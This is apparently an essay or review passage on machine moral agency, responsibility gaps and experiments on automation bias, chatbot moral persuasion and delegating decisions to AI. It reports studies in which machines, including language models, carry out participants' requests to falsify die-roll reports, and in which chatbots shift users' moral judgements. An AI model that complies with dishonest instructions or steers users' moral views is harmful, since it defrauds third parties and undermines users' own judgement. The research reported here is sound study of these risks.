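In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it moves, but it has never felt pain, so Véliz doubts that your pain was its reason for moving. She says algorithms resemble zombies in a few of the things they do, and that what people call a machine's values are at most items on a list, perhaps weighted by importance. She therefore rejects Moor's category of explicit ethical agents, which can work out ethical problems without being conscious. She thinks only a being capable of pleasure and pain could identify such problems and respond adequately.

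Véliz responds to the possible objection that behaving like a moral agent is all it takes to be one. Machines follow proxies for moral reasons, Véliz argues, and these proxies will sometimes fail. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a proxy for not making them suffer, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children. Other exceptions would follow, and the machine would still go wrong in situations nobody had anticipated.

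Véliz's more important worry is that blaming machines would let the people who built and deployed them escape blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains that Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, by contrast, would call some artificial agents accountable but not responsible, as we might a dog that damages property. We could then deal with a harmful program directly, by modifying or deleting it. But engineers can delete a faulty program without calling it accountable, and deleting it doesn't establish who should have tested it.

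The argument about proxies is about competence, so a machine that handled enough unfamiliar cases well would count against it. The argument about feeling doesn't depend on performance in the same way, but it doesn't show that machines should never make moral decisions. Moor also held that computers of the kind he discussed are not morally responsible, yet he was willing to let them decide a great deal. If Véliz is right, people who hand over a decision must still answer for it, but it is hard to work out which people must answer and for what.

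### The responsibility gap

We normally hold people responsible only for things they could influence, foresee and freely choose. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) traces the worry about learning machines to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias. When an ordinary machine goes wrong, we hold its designers, owners or operators responsible because they control how it works. But if a machine has changed its behaviour through experience, perhaps none of them could have predicted or prevented what it did. Matthias concluded that we must either accept some harms for which nobody is responsible or give up such machines and their benefits.

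In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons. He said that armies should not use weapons that cannot be responsible for what they do, because using them would undermine the principles of just war. Blaming the weapon would achieve nothing, since it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.

In the responsibility gaps Matthias describes, everyone may have acted reasonably. This differs from cases in which many people share the blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one such case, the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports all contributed. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person, but several people could have acted differently.

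Some philosophers think that the person who hands over a task can close the responsibility gap. Sven Nyholm, for example, argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, just as they can for human agents working under them. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that either we can trace the harm to people, who are then responsible, or blaming anyone would be inappropriate, and it is a mistake to demand that someone be blamed.

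Tigard may be right about blame, but an injured person can want other things too. A 2020 report for the European Commission on self-driving vehicles distinguishes having nobody to blame from having nobody to explain the harm and nobody to pay for it. Compulsory insurance could ensure payment even when no one was at fault, but it couldn't provide an explanation and wouldn't satisfy Sparrow.

### Danaher's case for handing over tragic choices

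Most of these writers assume that responsibility gaps are bad, but Danaher thinks some are worth having because they can spare people the burden of a tragic choice. He means a choice between two moral obligations where a person can meet only one but is still bound by the other. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it faces such a choice.

Danaher borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams to explain why a moral claim can persist after someone chooses against it. If you believe you were married on a Friday and then find that the date was a Saturday, you stop believing it was a Friday. If you want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and choose Aruba, you may go on wishing you had seen New York. Williams thought moral conflicts were more like the second case. A doctor who can save only one of two patients may always feel that she failed the other.

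Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. They say that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, or that the doctor should save whichever patient would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher disagrees, and adds that the burden is real even if these philosophers are right, because few people are certain enough of their moral theory to feel no regret.

Danaher argues that people cope with tragic choices in one of three ways. They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, get someone else to decide, or decide for themselves and live with the guilt and blame. Getting someone else to decide often just shifts the distress to that person. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other users from traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine could make the choice without suffering. But Danaher argues that we lose much of this benefit if we then search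 for a person to hold responsible, so we should sometimes accept that no one is responsible. He restricts the argument to tragic choices and to systems we have good reason to think are reliable and sensitive to the competing claims. He also warns that people who delegate too often may lose their own ability to judge.

A lottery might spare people from choosing as well as a machine would. Perry and Zarsky have defended lotteries for certain legal decisions. In Danaher's example of three sailors on a raft that will sink unless one of them goes overboard, drawing lots is quick and unbiased, and nobody has to judge whose life is worth most. Danaher agrees that lotteries are often right when competing claims are evenly balanced, and notes that computers can help run large ones. But a health service dividing money among hospitals and treatments faces claims that differ in many ways, and a random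 allocation would ignore those differences. Danaher thinks a machine could weigh them, perhaps using more information than any person could.

This shows that a lottery is not always enough, but it also raises a problem for Danaher. The machine needs a ranking of the claims to weigh them, and by Moor's limit a person has to set or approve it. That person makes the tragic choice in advance for thousands of patients. With a lottery, a person only has to judge that the claims are close enough to treat as equal.

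Danaher considers a related objection, that programming a trade-off makes the trade-off harder to ignore. He replies that we could design a system not to reveal how it balances the considerations. That might protect the managers' peace of mind, but it would make it harder to confirm that the system responds to the competing claims at all, which is one of his own conditions for using it. A patient's family might also reasonably think they are owed an explanation.

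Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation doesn't reduce responsibility. He argues that hospital managers who let a machine allocate their budget are as responsible for the result as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies by comparing the managers to two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field, and who can be blameless for doing so even if the ruling turns out to be questionable. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the farmers can ask the arbitrator to defend the ruling. Danaher also replies that we shouldn't blame people for the outcome of a tragic choice even when they make it themselves. If so, the managers don't need a machine to avoid blame, although using one might still make them feel better.

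Companies could also abuse the argument by describing ordinary business decisions as tragic. Danaher cites the charge that Facebook used the complexity of its advertising system to avoid responsibility for antisemitic advertisements. He would require an open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it. He also suggests social insurance funds to compensate people harmed by the machine's decisions.

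### Systems that decide, advise or ask questions

Someone facing a hard choice might want a machine's help without handing over the decision. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her father, who has early dementia, into a care home against his wishes. Philosophers have proposed several kinds of system that could help her.

The most ambitious kind of system would form a complete moral judgement and either carry it out or tell the daughter what to do. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself*, a paper on personalised moral assistants, sets out the main objection, which is that such systems take away people's chances to develop their own moral reasoning and don't allow for values that change with time and context. The daughter would also need some reason to accept the system's values over her own.

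Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, propose an adviser that applies the user's own values. They observe that people often fall short of their own standards because they lack time or information. A shopper who cares about hens, for example, may not know which eggs to buy. The adviser would ask about the user's principles, or work them out from answers about particular cases, then gather the facts and rank the options. The adviser is a version of the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact and is consistent and free of bias and passion. But its advice would always take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

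That should work well for eggs, but the daughter may not know how to rank her father's safety against his independence until she has to choose. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* makes the general criticism that people's values often change and that they don't always recognise the values they hold. Experts interviewed by Nautilus add that advisers of this kind won't improve users' ability to make their own decisions.

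Giubilini and Savulescu's partial answer is that unwelcome advice can make people think again. Someone who claims to be a strict utilitarian might be advised to give half her income to charity. She might then decide to give a third, or realise that she isn't a utilitarian after all. This could improve her judgement, but only if she questions the advice rather than simply following it.

An adviser that applies any values it receives would also help selfish and cruel people act more effectively. Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a panel of moral experts add basic filters, for instance to stop the adviser from recommending killing or stealing. They admit that it would then be unreliable in the rare cases where such an act is justified. The filters are built-in values, and somebody would have to choose the experts.

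Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, prefer a system that helps people reason and leaves the conclusion to them. It would continually question users, supply facts, and point out unclear concepts and faulty arguments. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI would do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it strengthened their capacity to decide for themselves. Such an assistant might ask a daughter deciding about a parent's care what she means by "safe", whether she has looked into care at home, and whether she would want her own children to overrule her.

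The main objection is that the assistant can't be as neutral as it seems. *AI Moral Enhancement*, which examines the proposal, notes that the assistant would also assess whether a user's judgement is ethically plausible, and this seems to require moral views of its own. Its choice of questions could also influence the result. The daughter may reach a different conclusion if it starts with the father's wishes than if it starts with her exhaustion. To ask good questions, the assistant would need some of the moral sensitivity that Graff doubts machines can have.

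A system that asks questions would also be slow. A doctor allocating ventilators in an emergency has no time for a Socratic dialogue, and a shopper who has already made up her mind about hens just needs to know which eggs to buy. The daughter has more time, and most of her problem is working out what matters to her, so such a system suits her best, as long as talking to a machine improves people's moral reasoning. Only experiments can establish whether it does.

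## Experiments on people who decide with a machine's advice

Experimenters can test how a machine's advice affects people's decisions by giving the advice to some people, withholding it from others and comparing what they do. Psychologists were doing this with aircraft controls in the 1990s. A pilot's other instruments usually show whether the computer is right, so researchers can count how often people follow its wrong advice. Researchers have no comparable way to check the answer to a moral dilemma, so the more recent experiments on moral advice are harder to interpret.

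### Students in a simulated cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine without looking for contrary evidence. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the machine didn't report it, and errors of commission, in which someone follows a wrong instruction from the machine although better information was available.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the method. Eighty students each "flew" eight trials of just over eight minutes on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, and pressed one button when their aircraft passed a marker on a map and others when gauges went into the red. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this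 group that the aid could make mistakes, but said the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without an aid missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and all but one followed at least one. They still did better overall than the students without an aid.

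| Events | Average handled correctly with the aid | Average handled correctly without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | (no aid to follow) |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The total counts every event equally when it makes the aid look worthwhile, which is the same sort of value judgement as setting a threshold. Five more correct responses in every hundred would be a good result if the events were all routine radio calls, but a terrible one if the events that the aid failed to announce were engine fires. Skitka also notes that the students scored almost exactly the same as the aid, which was right 88% of the time. They should have done much better, because they also had perfectly accurate gauges.

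These students were earning course credit and had nothing to lose, but professional pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system gave a false warning of an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs they could check. Nearly all of them shut down an engine anyway, then said in a questionnaire that such a warning was not enough by itself to diagnose a fire.

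*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes an earlier simulation in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Seventy-five percent of them shut it down, compared with 25% of the pilots who used a traditional checklist.

### Failing to check, or checking and deferring

Students can wrongly press the button for different reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias weak if people never consult the evidence against the machine, as when a student carelessly fails to look at the gauge. They call it strong if people know about the evidence but follow the machine anyway, as when a student sees a normal reading and still presses the button, treating the aid as a higher authority than the gauge. They focus on this deference because they think it interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty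 to use their own judgement when the stakes are high.

Some of the results from 1999 suggest that the students deferred to the aid. Those who agreed that it let them off-load responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), and so did those who thought it made them more accurate. However, they answered these questions after the flights, so they may have been explaining behavior they had already noticed. They also didn't think the aid was close to perfect, guessing on average that about 82% of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94%.

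In a later paper (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed automation bias mainly to people's limited attention and their wish to save effort. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the three found only a weak link between believing that computers make better decisions and following wrong instructions. They had found a strong link in earlier work, where people could see all the relevant information without searching for it. These findings seem compatible. When checking takes effort, many people don't check, and their opinion of computers makes little difference. When the contrary evidence is already in front of them, they need some other reason to ignore it, such as a belief that the computer knows better.

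People don't follow machines blindly, though. In a 2025 experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an aid advised people which way to manoeuvre. They followed its advice 75% of the time when it was right and 57% of the time when it was wrong, so they must have caught some of its mistakes. Making the aid more transparent didn't help them catch more. They followed 61% of the wrong recommendations from the transparent version and 51% from the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be chance. These percentages are rough because there were only eight wrong recommendations and a little over 50 participants.

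Skitka tested other remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid. During training, some crews were told that they could check the aid's instructions, others were told that they must, and a third group was taught about automation bias. The aid again gave six wrong instructions. Crews taught about automation bias followed 2.6 of them on average, compared with 3.3 for those told that they must check and 3.8 for those told only that they could. Neither the "Verify" message nor a second person made a measurable difference. None of the remedies reduced the number of events that people missed when the aid was silent.

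The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness seems to help, but crews who had been warned still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. The Act also requires two people to separately confirm some biometric matches. Skitka's result for pairs is less informative about this requirement, because the second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems and could rely on the first.

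### Making people answer for the result

Another possible remedy is accountability. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes accountability, which is being ready to explain your actions to others, from responsibility, which is an obligation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) made students using a flight simulator justify their strategies and results. According to Cummings, greater accountability led to fewer errors of omission and commission and better overall performance.

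The results for professional pilots were less clear. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of computerised aircraft fly simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance made fewer errors. That feeling may make pilots more careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to report it. Professional pilots may also already expect to answer for their mistakes, so that an experimenter's instructions add little.

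A 2017 experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in a simulated combat task with the help of an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. This fits the idea that accountable people check more and so depend less on the quality of the advice, though a single visual search task can't show how general the effect is.

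Wilkins objects that in earlier experiments the researcher was present and posed as an authority figure, so participants may partly have been responding to authority. To test whether accountability has an effect without an authority figure, he had 40 people play a computer simulation in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly on three of eleven measures: how many resources they shared, their own score and the partner's score. They did not differ significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions, the measure meant to show whether they felt accountable. This is weak evidence, and Wilkins points out that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

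What people have to justify probably matters too. The students had to explain how they had performed, which gave them a reason to check the aid. A doctor who has to explain only the decisions that go against a program, as Friedman and Kahn feared would happen with APACHE, has a reason to follow it more closely.

### Cummings's moral buffer

Cummings was concerned with systems that, unlike a simulator, can injure or kill people, such as weapons and medical devices. She proposed that their interfaces can act as a moral buffer, which lets users feel distant from the harm they cause. The distance may be physical, as when someone fires a missile from a thousand miles away, or emotional, as when the people at the other end appear only as symbols on a screen. A computer's recommendation can also make it less clear who is responsible. Cummings distinguished the buffer from what the psychologist Albert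 Bandura called moral disengagement, in which people stop judging their own conduct so that they can do something reprehensible. The buffer is a feature of the tool or procedure that makes disengagement easier.

Her main experimental support is Stanley Milgram's obedience studies of the early 1960s. Participants believed they were giving someone increasingly strong electric shocks in a memory test. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the person, but only 35% did when the person was somewhere else. She also cites the military psychologist Dave Grossman, who reports that soldiers have often refused to kill in hand-to-hand combat but almost never refused to fire from a great distance.

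This evidence supports the idea that distance makes it easier to harm people, but it doesn't show that a computer interface has the same effect. No computer recommended anything to Milgram's participants. Soldiers who fire from far away are also in less danger than those fighting hand to hand, and they have different training and orders.

A better test would keep the decision, the facts and the orders the same, and change only what users see, showing some a dot on a map and others a video of the person they are about to harm. If those who see the dot approve more harmful actions, or feel less responsible for them, that would support the hypothesis. It would count against the hypothesis if the two groups behaved and felt alike, or if people felt less responsible only when they really had less control, because then they would be judging their situation correctly rather than avoiding it. Facebook's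 moderators find the material they watch traumatic, which is some reason to think that screens don't always protect people, though the moderators aren't causing the harm.

A recent experiment tested the part of the hypothesis about who is in charge, but not the part about distance. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise an autonomous delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. In each video, the drone got into difficulty and the screen showed six possible actions. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, a simulated AI left all six actions available or greyed out those it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. On the last flight, the drone crashed whatever participants did. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were, on a scale from 1 to 7.

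People who had only one available action felt less responsible than people who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. The other three groups didn't differ significantly from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ between groups either. Faas and colleagues say in their summary that the same was true of ratings of the AI's responsibility, but their detailed results include a significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups. It is therefore unclear whether people who felt less responsible shifted some of the responsibility to the AI.

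It is unclear whether this is a moral buffer. People with one available action could only accept it or do nothing, so it seems reasonable for them to feel less responsible. The other groups are more puzzling, since none of their options could have saved the drone on the last flight, yet they felt more responsible because they thought they had a choice. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers controls that make no difference, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices".

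The experiment also presents designers with a trade-off, because the only restriction that made the drone safer was the one that left people feeling least responsible for it. Over the first nine flights, people with a single option made the best decisions, while those with two did no better than those with six. Real overseers may not face the same trade-off, because the participants were novices and no actual drone crashed.

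Some evidence suggests a similar effect when the decision is about people. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) summarises research in which users seemed less responsible for racial bias when an AI had contributed to the decision.

### When the advice is about right and wrong

Researchers who study moral advice often use trolley dilemmas, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, you can stop it only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of using the switch but not of pushing the man.

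In 2023, Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl reported that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and that the advice influenced people's judgements anyway. People may therefore adopt a moral view from a program that would have given them the opposite view on another occasion. The experiment used an early version of ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how consistent current models are.

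More recent work suggests that a direct challenge can change many people's minds. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 people in Japan, 56 of them aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83, to judge the switch and footbridge trolley dilemmas on a six-point scale. Each participant then read an argument from ChatGPT against their judgement. In response, 32% changed sides in the switch dilemma and 37% in the footbridge dilemma. People were more likely to change sides if they had been unsure or had found the decision difficult. Their general trust in AI and their experience with language models made no clear difference, so scepticism about AI may offer little protection. In the footbridge dilemma, older people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more likely to change sides.

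The experiment's main weakness is that it had no comparison group that reconsidered the dilemmas without reading an argument, and none that read an argument written by a person. Some people would probably have changed their answers just because they were asked twice. Tamura and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. Changing your mind after hearing a good argument also isn't a mistake in the way that following a false fire alarm is. Still, it is worrying that the program gave everyone an argument against the side they had taken, and about a third of them changed their answers.

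### Models with a moral outlook

A chatbot could have more influence if it always argued from the same moral theory. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. One argued from deontology, which judges acts by moral rules such as a rule against killing, and the other from utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they judged each dilemma again after discussing it with one of the two models, in an average of about two and a half exchanges. Two weeks later, they judged the same dilemmas a third time, without a model.

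It would be misleading just to count how often people approved of sacrificing someone. A person who refuses might feel strongly about not harming anyone, or might care little about how many people survive. Lyu and colleagues therefore used a method called process dissociation, which compares dilemmas where the harmful act would do more good than harm with dilemmas where it would not. In the standard version, let a be the share of harmful acts that someone rejects when the harm outweighs the good, and b the share that the person rejects when the good outweighs the harm. Then

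utilitarian inclination U = a − b

deontological inclination D = b / (1 − U).

Someone who rejects 90% of the acts that do more harm than good and 50% of those that do more good than harm has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. If a conversation with the utilitarian model lowered the 50% to 30%, U would rise to 0.6 and D would fall only to 0.75.

Each model shifted people towards its own theory. Right after the conversations, the group that had talked to the utilitarian model scored 0.98 standard deviations higher than the other group on utilitarian inclination, and the group that had talked to the deontological model scored 0.90 higher on deontological inclination. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.73 and 0.53. Neither model significantly reduced people's inclination towards the opposing theory, so people seem to have given more weight to one consideration without abandoning the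 other.

Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. They may be right, but the dilemmas were the same each time, so some people may just have remembered their earlier answers. The study also had no third group talking to an ordinary chatbot, so we can't tell how much of each change came from the moral theory and how much from discussing the dilemmas at all. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, since both talked to a model and only its outlook varied.

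Few people ever have to decide whether to push a stranger off a bridge, but in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the models also influenced how people evaluated contested social and political policies. This makes it less likely that memory explains the whole effect, and it means that a developer's choice of moral outlook could influence opinions on subjects that users never raised with the chatbot. But these models had instructions to argue from a single theory through 20 dilemmas. A chatbot that offers several views, or that people consult once a month about a quarrel with a friend, might influence them much less.

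### Agreeing with the decision but not the reasons

Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed adviser would apply the user's own values, but advice can match a person's preferred decision, his reasons, or both. Suppose a father who cares most about his family is deciding whether to accept a promotion. One adviser might recommend refusing it because his children need him, and another because he would then be free for a bigger offer later. He may welcome both recommendations, but only the first is based on what he cares about most. A third adviser might recommend accepting because the money would help him care for his children, which appeals to his values but leads to the opposite decision.

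In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the United States and Britain a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas like this one. For each dilemma, participants read replies from three chatbots. One matched both the decision their values favoured and the reasons for it, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. Participants then chose which chatbot they would prefer to ask for advice.

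People most often chose the adviser that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. It received 40% of the choices, about 8 percentage points more than the adviser that matched both and 10 points more than the one that matched only the decision. Random choice would have given each adviser about a third, so the preference was modest. This may be because people who ask for advice already know the case for their own side and want to hear the best case for the other, in terms they can accept.

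This preference weakened when participants imagined using the advisers for new tasks. They shifted towards the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision, although no adviser was consistently the favourite. The share who refused to use any adviser rose from 12% when it would only give advice to 38% when it would act on their behalf. People may therefore refuse to delegate a decision even to an adviser that shares their values.

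Park and colleagues measured which adviser people said they would use, not whether they followed its advice. They also inferred the "matching" decision from each person's questionnaire answers. A father who scored high on caring for others might still have wanted the promotion, in which case the adviser classified as disagreeing with him was recommending what he already planned to do.

These studies of moral advice measured changes in people's answers or their choice of adviser, so none shows whether talking to a machine improves people's reasoning, as Lara and Deckers hope their Socratic assistant would. To test the assistant, researchers would need to define better reasoning, perhaps as noticing more of the people affected or giving reasons that hold up against objections, and then see whether users still reasoned better without the assistant.

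### From the laboratory to a working day

The rates in these experiments don't show how often machines mislead people at work, because the experimenters decided how often the machine would be wrong. In the 1999 experiment, the aid gave wrong instructions on 6 of 100 events and students followed 65% of those instructions, so they took about four wrong actions per 100 events. If the aid had given a wrong instruction on only one event in 10,000 and the students had followed it just as readily, they would have taken less than one wrong action per 10,000 events.

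But people might not behave the same way with such an aid. They may stop checking it altogether after years without seeing it fail, or learn exactly where it goes wrong if they use a flawed one every day. The stakes and the time available also differ between jobs. The doctors in the SUPPORT study had real patients and more than seven seconds to decide, and the computer's predictions hardly changed what they did.

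## Experiments on people who hand the decision to a machine

In the experiments on advice, a person always made the final decision. Other experiments let people hand the decision over, and measure how many do so, what they tell the machine to do, and how others treat them afterwards. Economists call the one who hands over a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. In these experiments, the agent may be a person or a machine.

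### Reluctance to let machines decide

In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) studied tasks that affected a third party. People hesitated to hand such a task to a machine, and impartial observers were fairly critical of those who did. Neither how well people thought the machine would perform nor how much they trusted it explained the results, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people dislike the use of machines in moral matters as such. They reached this conclusion by elimination, so a reason they didn't measure could still explain the results.

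Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, ran nine online studies with people in the United States and Canada. In most of them, one group read a story in which a human made a decision, and another group read the same story with a machine making it. Participants then rated how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision, on a scale from 1 to 5. For life-and-death choices on the road, a human driver scored 4.33 and a computer program 2.80. For parole decisions, a committee scored 3.42 and a computer 1.80.

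People might have expected the machine to choose badly, so other studies specified the outcome. In one story, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. Surgery could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. In one study, either a doctor or a computer chose surgery and Jason died; the doctor scored 2.81 and the computer 1.91. In a later study Jason recovered, and the doctor scored 3.43 and the computer 2.71. A computer whose decision led to Jason's recovery was therefore about as acceptable as a doctor whose decision led to his death, though the two studies described the doctor and computer slightly differently.

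Bigman and Gray think people object partly because machines seem to lack a full mind, meaning the ability to think and to feel. Their participants rated machines low on both, and those ratings statistically accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. When the researchers gave the computer an expressive voice and had it describe its emotions, people credited it with somewhat more feeling but were not significantly more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that an emotional computer is also unnerving, which could have cancelled out the benefit.

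Evidence of competence worked better, but only when people could compare deciders. When people chose between a doctor and a computer that both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the computer. When the computer's success rate was raised to 95%, 72% chose it. Most people thus agreed with Moor that a large enough advantage in competence should determine who decides. Yet when separate groups each rated a single decider, a higher success rate made no significant difference, and the 95% computer scored slightly lower than the 75% doctor. In another study of 100 people, 64 chose a doctor advised by the computer, 32 chose the doctor alone and four chose the computer alone.

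Bigman and Gray tested only moral decisions, so the aversion they found may extend to machines making any important decision. Their participants were also judging how somebody else's decision should be made, and had no decision of their own to hand to a machine.

### Passing on a real choice

In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), 5,639 participants across two experiments could choose between two charitable donations or delegate the choice. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would provide vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both nets and supplements reduce deaths among young children. Depending on their group, participants could delegate to an AI or to another participant, and those who delegated would never learn which donation the delegate had picked.

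In the first experiment, mostly with students, 17% delegated the decision when they could give it to the AI, and about 7% when they could give it to the other person. In the second, with representative samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 28% and 18%. Most people in both experiments decided for themselves, but participants were more willing to delegate to a machine than to a stranger.

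The second experiment also compared real donations with hypothetical ones. When the money was real, delegation to the AI rose from 26% to 30%, while delegation to a person fell from 21% to 16%. People who could delegate to the AI also rated its ability to make such decisions slightly higher when the money was real, at 2.81 out of 5 rather than 2.63. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people who want to avoid a difficult decision persuade themselves that the machine will make it well. Chance determined who faced a real choice, so the groups' earlier opinions of AI are unlikely to explain the difference. But the difference is small, and the wish to avoid responsibility can't fully explain the preference for the AI, since people also preferred it when the donations were hypothetical.

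In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said it would decide better, and 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among the few who delegated to a person, 4% said the person would decide better, and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. These answers don't show whether people sincerely thought the AI was the better judge or found it a more respectable excuse.

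### Getting a machine to cheat

Participants in the donation experiments had nothing to gain personally. The working paper *Bad Machines Corrupt Good Morals* had warned that AI might let people profit from wrongdoing "while feeling good about themselves". *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reported 13 experiments testing whether people cheat more when they act through a machine.

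The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen, reported each one, and earned one US cent per spot reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest person earned 35 cents and someone who reported a six every time earned 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups used a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

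| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each roll | About 95% |
| A machine following rules | Stated what to report for each of the six possible rolls | About 75% |
| A machine trained on examples | Chose an honest, a partly dishonest or a fully dishonest set of past reports | About 50% |
| A machine pursuing a goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

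The first study had 597 participants, who had to use the method assigned to them. The second had 801, and those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to many people's reluctance to see themselves as liars, even when they would like the extra money. Someone writing rules has to spell out the lie, for instance by entering "report 6" next to a roll of 1. Turning a dial towards profit only expresses a preference, and the machine works out which numbers to falsify. The dial therefore distances users from their own dishonest act, whereas Cummings's moral buffer distances them from the people they harm.

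This explanation fits the order of the results but doesn't account for all of them. Honesty fell from 95% to 75% when people wrote rules, even though rules leave no room for vagueness, and the researchers had not expected this. Perhaps it is easier to write a dishonest rule once than to type ten false reports. Köbis and colleagues had also predicted that more people would choose to delegate when the instructions could be vague, but this did not happen.

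The 15% figure is close to what chance would produce, because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest and people turning it at random would have chosen that position about 14% of the time. But random turning would have put only about a sixth of the dishonest participants at full profit. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, which summarises the research, reports that between a third and a half went that far. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the totals reported instead of sorting people into categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial. The increase in cheating is therefore real, but the fall from 50% to 15% partly reflects how many dishonest options each group had.

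If these results carry over to workplaces, the choice between a dial and a list of rules affects how many people will ask for something dishonest. A designer would need some moral sensitivity to notice this, because the choice looks like a question of convenience. Köbis and colleagues mention a ride-hailing algorithm, set to maximise profit, that prompted drivers to relocate so as to create an artificial shortage and raise fares. A manager could set that goal without asking for the shortage.

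### Agents who refuse and agents that comply

In their third study, Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a language model. Participants requested some cheating in about a quarter of the instructions, roughly the same share as with explicit rules, and they did not request significantly more cheating from the language model than from the human.

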